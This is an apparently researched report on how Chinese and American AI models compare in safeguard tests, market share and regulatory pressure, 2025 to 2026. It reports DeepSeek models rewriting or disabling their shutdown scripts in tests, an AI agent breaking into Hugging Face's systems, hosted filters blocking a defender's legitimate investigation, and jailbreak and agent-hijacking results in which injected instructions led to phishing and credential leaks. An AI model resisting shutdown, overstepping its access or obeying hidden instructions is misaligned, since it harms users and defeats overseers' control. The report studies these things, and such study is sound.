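Government institutes, companies and independent groups have tested whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards than rival models. Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

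### DeepSeek in September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In one test, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

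These percentages measure how easily a publicly known trick can get a model to comply. They don't measure harm, because a model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer, or one that a search engine would have found. They also don't show how DeepSeek's own app would have responded, since CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines.

CAISI also tested the hijacking of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. In a hijacking, an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.

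Attacks succeeded 12 times as often against DeepSeek's models as against the American models, but without the underlying rates, the problem could be small or very large. A 1% success rate against the American models would mean 12% against DeepSeek's, and an 8% rate would mean 96%. The American rate can't have been above about 8.3%, because DeepSeek's would then have exceeded 100%.

The jailbreak result is more relevant than the hijacking result to whether permissiveness wins customers. Refusals mainly protect other people, and some customers might prefer a model that refuses less. Hijacking mainly endangers the customer. A company gains nothing from an agent that obeys strangers, so this weakness can't be a reason to choose DeepSeek.

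The comparison also mixed hosted models with open-weight ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, but this can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The only American model in the comparison that anyone could download was gpt-oss. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, it resisted the jailbreaks about as well as the hosted models did, and openness alone can't explain DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate. NIST's summary gives only one figure for all the American models.

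### Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI did not report any jailbreak or hijacking results for the next two Chinese models it evaluated. Its late 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption. On two tests of hacking ability, the model scored higher than gpt-oss on one (50.5% against 42.2%) and lower on the other (40.0% against 49.5%), while GPT-5 beat both models. CAISI also found that the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. In May, CAISI (2026) reported on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

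CAISI tested safeguards in much more detail for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three tests with quite different results.

1. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, all with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.
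2. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to attack a system. The tasks did not mention any malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused.
3. CAISI asked sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether it was correct.

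The exploit result is the hardest to interpret. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that refuses to write them also refuses defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in of summer 2026. A developer might allow these tasks deliberately or might not have trained the model to recognise them. Either way, the model helps an attacker who doesn't mention an illegal purpose.

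CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. In a tougher test, an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. R1-0528 had done very badly in hijacking tests less than a year earlier, so Chinese open-weight models can differ greatly from one another.

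For the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American developers' filters on, as the public would encounter them, and ran the Chinese models without any. This comparison is realistic for somebody who downloads GLM-5.2, but it doesn't describe Z.ai's own service, and CAISI notes that tests of the hosted versions might have come out differently. All the models still had their refusal training, which people with the necessary skills can remove from any downloaded model, so the results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2.

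CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. They published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the company still had a chance to strengthen the model's refusals.

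K3 was much less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a test using 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary user of those models could not have got the same results.

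### How much an attacker gains from a download

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one works, while a model with a 70% chance needs only two. One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of the probability. The simulation also had no defenders, and failed attempts on a real network would alert them. On a poorly watched network, though, an attacker with a weaker model may still succeed by spending more time and money.

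Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other three.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. During this gap, defenders can use a restricted model to fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. UK AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

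Z.ai narrowed the gap again with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181.

These scores can be used to estimate the share of a capability that a refusal denies, 1 − *a* × *q*, where *a* is the chance of finding a substitute and *q* is the substitute's quality. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3, so *a* is close to 1 for a well-funded attacker. The value of *q* is also about 1 for finding flaws, so withholding Mythos 5 denies that attacker almost nothing. For exploiting flaws, *q* is 54.4 / 78.0, or about 0.7, so withholding the model still denies about 30%. Test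 scores are not proportional to damage, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that restricting a closed model can become pointless for one skill while it still works for another.

Other testers also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

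### The same model with and without filters

Comparing GLM-5.2 with a hosted American model can't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. Concordia AI separated the two better in its November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an August update of the model CAISI had tested, by testing the same model with and without filters.

When Concordia AI attacked the DeepSeek model with jailbreaks that it adjusted to the model's behaviour, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding filters raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Concordia AI rated the filtered model at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Customers of DeepSeek's hosted service and people who download the weights therefore get quite different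 levels of protection.

In the shutdown test, the model rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. The test measures how far a model will go to finish its task, and no user asked for anything harmful. Concordia AI noticed that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in real use might be better or worse.

Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found nearly the same rate in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The two groups used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a plain instruction seems to have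 worked at least as well as DeepSeek's filters, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can give that instruction. This would not help against misuse, because a malicious user has no reason to give it.

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment at a price agreed in advance, but it did not design the tests or approve the findings. Some results are unflattering, but the assessment also found that the model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested and could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy requires tests without filters before the company publishes the weights of its more capable models.

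### Nationality, openness and effort

A gap in safeguards between a Chinese open-weight model and an American hosted one can have three causes. The developer's country may matter because of its laws or market. Openness matters because a provider can't filter or monitor a model that someone else runs. Developers also put different amounts of effort into safety training and testing.

Openness has a large effect, and Concordia AI's figures measure it best because only the filters changed between its tests. They still leave out some of it, since a hosted provider can also ban abusive customers and fix weaknesses after release.

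Differences among Chinese open-weight models suggest that developers' effort also makes a large difference. The cloud company Ubicloud ran standard safety benchmarks on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra and a Claude model. Kimi was practically level with Claude, and Nemotron was within 1.4 points of it. DeepSeek averaged 78.9 across five tests, against 93.6 for Nemotron, and on one test it scored 59 against Nemotron's 99. Kimi and DeepSeek are both Chinese and open-weight, so neither trait can explain the difference between them. Concordia AI later found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than the version released in April.

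Ubicloud's results are also the main evidence that the gap between open and closed models may be small. Three of the four models refused 96 to 99% of standard harmful requests, and a published collection of old jailbreaks never worked on them. But a test can't distinguish between models when most score close to the maximum, and Ubicloud warns buyers not to rely on these scores alone. Developers can also train their models to resist public jailbreaks. The gap tends to be small on familiar tests and larger when attackers adapt or when the harmful work looks like ordinary programming. CAISI saw both patterns in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but helped with every exploit task.

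Effort doesn't always produce strong safeguards, either. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic researchers reported that simple techniques for getting past safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time against GLM-5.3 and never against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing a downloadable model with its own protected service, so most of this gap could come from openness. Even without the comparison, GLM-5.3's result is poor for a model with such strong hacking skills.

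Nationality is the hardest cause to measure, because testers would need to compare Chinese open-weight models with American and European ones under the same conditions. The few available comparisons don't suggest that it has a large effect on refusals. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and the American model Nemotron scored about the same in Ubicloud's tests. If the American model gpt-oss did resist the jailbreaks in 2025, it did much better than DeepSeek's Chinese models, but GLM-5.2, also Chinese, later refused most malicious hacking requests.

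European and American companies can also do badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, and ranked Mistral last. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The index grades companies on matters such as governance and risk assessment, so Mistral's grade doesn't prove that its models refuse less than DeepSeek's.

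A developer's nationality clearly affects political censorship. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. Chinese law requires developers to control political content but has not so far made them equally strict about hacking or biology.

### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

Critics can reasonably object that CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, which describes the centre as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Lutnick said of the DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates" and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Commerce Department also runs the programme that promotes American AI exports.

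CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's statements that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not claiming any model was superior in general. CAISI has also published results that don't help American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which made it harder to pick only those unfavourable to DeepSeek.

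Testers with other interests broadly agree with CAISI. UK AISI found the same weak safeguards in open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese group working for DeepSeek, found that jailbreaks greatly reduced the safety scores of DeepSeek's model. CAISI therefore probably didn't invent or greatly exaggerate the weaknesses, but outsiders can't repeat some of CAISI's safeguard tests because they are private.

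The choice of comparison is a more serious problem. CAISI's instructions single out Chinese models, and its safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with hosted American models and other Chinese open-weight ones, but not with gpt-oss, Nemotron or any of Mistral's models. A reader who sees only these results could easily attribute a weakness to China when it comes from publishing weights. CAISI could address much of this problem by running the same tests on American and European open-weight models, with no filters on any of the models.

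## Market share and the reasons buyers give, 2025 to 2026

By most counts, Chinese models gained users faster than American ones in 2025 and 2026. The counts measure different things, and none covers the whole market. They also don't show why buyers switched, which matters because a gain from low prices affects safety rules differently than one from weak safeguards.

### Downloads and derivatives

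*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Over the whole period, Chinese developers had 6.3% and American developers 27.5%.

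Unaffiliated users and international online groups published the models behind 57.6% of downloads in the last year, a share much larger than China's lead. The largest single publisher, with 16.4%, was a community that repackages other developers' models for use on personal computers. When it repackages a Qwen model, the download doesn't count as Chinese, so China's 17.1% share probably understates the use of models of Chinese origin. Most of that 17.1% came from two developers, DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen team (4.6%).

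Download counts also do not measure how much a model is used. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon.

Another measure is the number of derivatives, or modified versions. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 100,000, the most for any model family. This is good evidence that developers like working with Qwen but weak evidence of use, since Longpre and colleagues found that only 45% of the site's 1.88 million models had ever reached 200 downloads.

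### Tokens

Many claims about Chinese market share come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use models from dozens of companies through one account. It publishes weekly rankings by token share. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in 2025. The headline is wrong about "global usage" because the figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), which covers only OpenRouter traffic.

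The Chinese share kept rising in 2026. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported that figure in February, when free promotions were affecting the counts. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, reports that Chinese models passed American ones in the first half of March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by 22 November they had led for 30 consecutive weeks, so the run began in the week ending 3 May.

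In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Its nine most used models included six Chinese models, which handled 111.2 trillion tokens (53%), and three American models, which handled 19.2 trillion (9%). The total Chinese and American shares could be higher, since models outside the top nine handled the other 38%. One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 31% of all tokens.

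OpenRouter's data leaves out vendors' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that people run on their own machines. A large company that uses Claude or GPT every day probably has a contract with Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, so its tokens aren't counted. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's data as skewed towards models not available through an API elsewhere. The data also omits private use of downloaded Chinese models, but that use seems unlikely to be large enough to offset the missing American contracts.

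A second platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, shows a similar trend. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models from all countries processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026.

Token share also depends on how people use a model. In mid-2026 the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, four of them Chinese, but Google had 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%, according to Shrivastava's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026). Open-weight models handled fewer requests, but longer ones. This changed in August, when DeepSeek passed Google, which had led weekly requests for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

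### Leading in use and trailing in revenue

Luong compares two models that had the same score, 47, on an index of capability in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. Suppose that customers run 3,000 million tokens through Kimi and 1,000 million through GPT-5.2 in a month:

- Kimi has 75% of the tokens and all of the downloads, since nobody can download GPT-5.2.
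- If Moonshot served every Kimi customer itself, it would earn 3,000 × $1.20 = $3,600. OpenAI would earn 1,000 × $4.81 = $4,810.
- But Kimi's weights are public. Suppose that customers run 1,000 million of the Kimi tokens on their own machines and buy another 1,000 million from cloud companies that pay Moonshot nothing. Moonshot then earns 1,000 × $1.20 = $1,200, or 20% of the combined revenue.

According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models rose from 31% of the platform's tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, so their average token cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

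The gap also appears in single tasks. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software to a given design. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. The article appeared on a Chinese state news site, which has no reason to play down Chinese success.

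Companies are also more likely to use closed models in finished products. SlashData, a research firm, surveyed about 1,400 developers for Mozilla in May 2026. Of those adding AI to their software, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of open-model users had put them into production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the production rates were 57% and 73%.

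| Measure | Period | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, models under a year old | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| OpenRouter tokens, top nine models only | 16–22 November 2026 | At least 53% | At least 9% |
| OpenRouter spending on writing software, leading model from each country | November 2026 | 10.1% | 22% |

### Price and capability

Price probably explains more of the Chinese gains in token share than anything else. The main evidence is the growth in use by AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task and resend their instructions, files and earlier results each time. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026.

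Over a long agent session, a small difference in price per token becomes a large difference in the bill. In early January, users of agents paid more per million tokens than people using models directly ($1.00 against $0.82), but by November they paid much less ($0.12 against $0.41). The four most-used models in late November were all Chinese and had "Flash" in their names, a label companies give to smaller, cheaper versions. Buyers who wanted the most capable or least restricted Chinese model would have no particular reason to choose a Flash version.

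DeepSeek's price rise of 16 August 2026 is a partial test of whether buyers choose its models for their low price. Mozilla reports that the company raised its prices for output, the text a model writes, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Its models still took the top two places in November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts use of the leading Chinese models at about 61 trillion tokens a week in mid-September, and by November it had risen to 111 trillion. Continued use after a price rise could mean that buyers wanted something besides a low price. But DeepSeek had also released newer models by then, and its prices had started so far below those of closed models that it could raise them several times over and still be cheaper.

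Price alone can't explain the timing; the models also had to become good enough. DeepSeek was already cheap in November 2025, but MiniMax M2 was then the only Chinese model in OpenRouter's top nine. OpenRouter reports that only a few labs had models that worked well as agents in January and February 2026, and that open-weight models took over the token ranking as they caught up. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one long programming test, scoring 74.4 against 75.1, but scored only 13.0 against 26.0 on a harder one, according to 赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*.

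These facts are consistent with buyers choosing the cheapest model that is good enough for each job. As Chinese models improved, they became good enough for more jobs. American models kept the hardest and best-paid work, where a failed task costs more than the tokens do.

### Local control and licence terms

Some buyers want to run a model on their own computers so that nobody else sees their data. In SlashData's survey, 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy. Many governments also have rules that favour local control. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of data for critical work.

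Privacy can explain downloads much better than it can explain tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter customers send their data to someone else's servers whichever model they choose, so they don't get the privacy of running their own copy. At most, they can keep their data out of China by picking an American or European host for a Chinese model. Local control therefore didn't cause most of the gain in Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic.

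Mozilla also reports that 31% of buyers gave priority to licence terms and 26% to ownership. These figures don't show that permissive licences decided which models buyers chose. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* found in a survey of companies that the most used open tools in January 2025 were Meta's and Google's. Companies used Meta's Llama even though its licence was one of the more restrictive among well-known open models. French models had only 1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, although Mistral had published several under Apache 2.0.

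Licences probably influence buyers mainly through price. The MIT and Apache licences let any cloud company sell access to a model, so several hosts compete to offer the same one, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. The number of companies serving models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Only OpenAI and its chosen partners can sell GPT, so OpenAI can set prices that also cover its research costs. Buyers may therefore choose a permissively licensed model for its lower price without ever having read the licence.

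### Fear of being cut off

The American order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may also have pushed foreign buyers towards open-weight models. Eleven days later, in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) reported worries about the reliability of American AI services. Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% that month, according to Mozilla data cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

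A 90% rise in a month is fast even for 2026, when paid tokens on OpenRouter grew by about 45% a month on average, or 52-fold between early January and late November. But the 90% covers the models that were most popular in June, and models usually become the most popular because they have just grown quickly, so part of the difference comes from how the group was chosen.

Other evidence suggests that the order was not the main cause. Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for six weeks before the order. Z.ai also launched GLM-5.2 in June, so customers who moved to it that month could have been reacting to the order, the new model or both. GLM-5.2 was not among the five open-weight models that Shrivastava lists as having the most tokens in June. The growth went mainly to cheap models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whereas somebody who had just lost Fable 5 would want the strongest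 available replacement.

Fear of being cut off could still strongly affect slower decisions, such as a ministry's choice of model for the next five years. Those decisions would not appear in June's token counts, and SlashData finished its survey before the order. Repeating the survey with foreign and American buyers separated would measure the effect much better.

### The Hugging Face investigation

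The best-known case of a buyer choosing a Chinese model because American ones refused too much comes from Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems over a weekend. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. The agent ran its own code on one of the company's machines, stole login credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

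Hugging Face noticed the break-in with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. To work out what the intruder had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters, describe the models as leading American ones.

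The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Because the work stayed in-house, the company also never sent the stolen credentials in the log to anyone outside.

At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An American company's agent had therefore carried out the attack, and the filters on commercial American models had slowed the defence.

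According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, even though it makes its money from open models and its chief executive has opposed restrictions on them. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

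The case is strong evidence that refusals can decide which model an organization uses, because Hugging Face tried the stricter models first and switched only when they failed. It is weaker evidence about Chinese models. The filters that interfered belonged to the hosted services, and GLM-5.2 ran without any because Hugging Face hosted it. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 itself refuses most openly malicious hacking requests. An American open-weight model might also have worked, but Hugging Face doesn't report trying one.

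This case also has almost no effect on the market figures. Hugging Face ran the model privately, so its tokens did not appear in OpenRouter's figures. The number of tokens was also probably small. If each of the 17,000 events took 1,000 tokens to analyse and the company repeated the analysis 100 times, it would have used 1.7 billion tokens. GLM-5.3 Flash alone handled about 7,000 times as many on OpenRouter in one week of November, 12.2 trillion.

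OpenAI soon solved the problem for this customer without loosening its filters for everyone. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders a less restricted service. If such programmes grow, fewer defenders will need to look for a model with weaker safeguards, although small companies may struggle to get vetted in the middle of an attack.

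### When laxity cost Grok its access

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had looser limits on sexual content than its main American rivals. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them and post the results publicly. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

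On 10 January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

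xAI and X changed the product quickly. On 9 January they limited image generation on X to paying users, which critics dismissed as putting a price on abuse. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users or anyone else. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again.

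The earlier inequality for registries, E > p × S, fits these events well. Musk's companies gained some extra use (E) from looser rules. When governments began blocking the service, the chance of exclusion (p) rose from almost zero to near certainty in some countries, and the business at stake (S) included X as well as Grok. The companies gave up much of that extra use within days.

Grok's laxity attracted use, judging by the number of images, and there is little sign that the scandal drove away American customers. Apptopia, a research firm, put Grok's share of the American chatbot market at 17.8% in January 2026, up from 14% in December. X promotes Grok heavily to its own users, so the rise doesn't reliably measure demand for a looser chatbot, but the pressure on xAI came from governments rather than departing customers.

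Among software developers, by contrast, Grok lost ground. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of 1 December 2025, with 652 billion tokens, or 12% of the total. By late November 2026, xAI had no model in the top nine. Developers moved to models that were cheaper or better for running agents, despite Grok's reputation for few restrictions.

The blocks worked because Grok is a hosted service. Neither Indonesia nor Z.ai could have blocked or changed the copy of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's machines.

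### How much weak safeguards explain

The most direct evidence of demand for models that refuse less is how often people download copies altered to do so. No text model altered this way was among the ten most downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' data for the year to August 2025. The tenth had 0.8% of downloads, so no single such copy had more than that, though their combined share could be larger.

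Another sign would be growth in uses where refusals get in the way. Aubakirova and Midha found some of this in 2025. Roleplay, in which a user writes fiction or talks with a model that plays a character, made up about half of the tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter and about a third of those processed by Chinese ones. They thought lighter content filters were part of the appeal. A customer who wants sexual or violent fiction, for example, might leave a strict model for a laxer one.

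By late November 2026, agents were sending 8.3 times as many tokens as people, so people accounted for roughly a tenth of all tokens. Even on the very generous assumption that all of people's tokens went to Chinese models, and only because those models refuse less, weak safeguards would explain about 10 points of a Chinese share of at least 53%. If only roleplay counted, and it still made up a third of people's use, the figure would be closer to 3 points. Security work by agents would add something, but agents do much more programming that no provider would refuse. Weak safeguards could explain a somewhat larger share of spending, because people pay about three times as much per token as agents.

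Buyers' answers are consistent with a low estimate of how much refusals affect their choices. Mozilla reports that buyers cite cost, privacy, licence terms and ownership, but not refusals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may not admit to wanting a model that refuses less, and a survey can miss reasons it doesn't list.

Weak safeguards might also attract buyers indirectly by making a model cheaper. A host that runs no filters uses less computing power, and a developer that does little safety testing can release sooner. These savings may be real, but filters can't plausibly account for a tenfold difference in price per token. Chinese models with stronger refusals also don't seem to sell worse. Kimi K2.6 refused about as many harmful requests as Claude in Ubicloud's tests, and Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro ranked second in spending on writing software.

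On this evidence, weak safeguards account for a few percentage points of Chinese models' token share, and probably not more than ten. Open weights account for far more, through low prices and competition between hosts. Open weights also make safeguards easier to remove, so Chinese suppliers can spread weakly protected models even though weak protection wins them few customers.

OpenRouter could measure the effect of filters more directly by comparing hosts that sell DeepSeek's models with filters to hosts that sell the same models without them. If customers moved to the unfiltered hosts when prices and speeds were equal, that would show how much they value a model that refuses less.

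## Pressure on safety rules in other countries and companies, 2025 to 2026

Weak safeguards seem to attract few customers to Chinese suppliers, but permissive exports could damage safety rules elsewhere even with a small market share. The first way is bypass, in which a user refused by one supplier turns to a less restricted model, so the rule stays in force but achieves less. The second is commercial pressure, in which a company relaxes its own safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The third is political argument, in which a government drops or delays a rule and cites foreign competitors as the reason.

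The date of a decision is better evidence of its cause than the stated reason, because companies that want to cut costs and politicians who dislike regulation can both gain by blaming China.

### Users who go around a restriction

In the clearest case of bypass, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its own break-in, and GLM-5.2 did the work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see the same pattern on a larger scale in June 2026. The day after the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model anyone could use across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model based on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls.

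Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. The advertising was probably a response to the order, but the models would almost certainly have appeared anyway, because training a model takes much longer than a day. The announcements are good evidence that suppliers saw an opportunity, but weak evidence that many customers switched.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves AI use to places where nobody can monitor it. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organization had prohibited. That figure combines known and suspected use. The employees may also have wanted a familiar chatbot rather than one with weaker safeguards, so the survey mostly supports the narrower claim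 that people get around bans.

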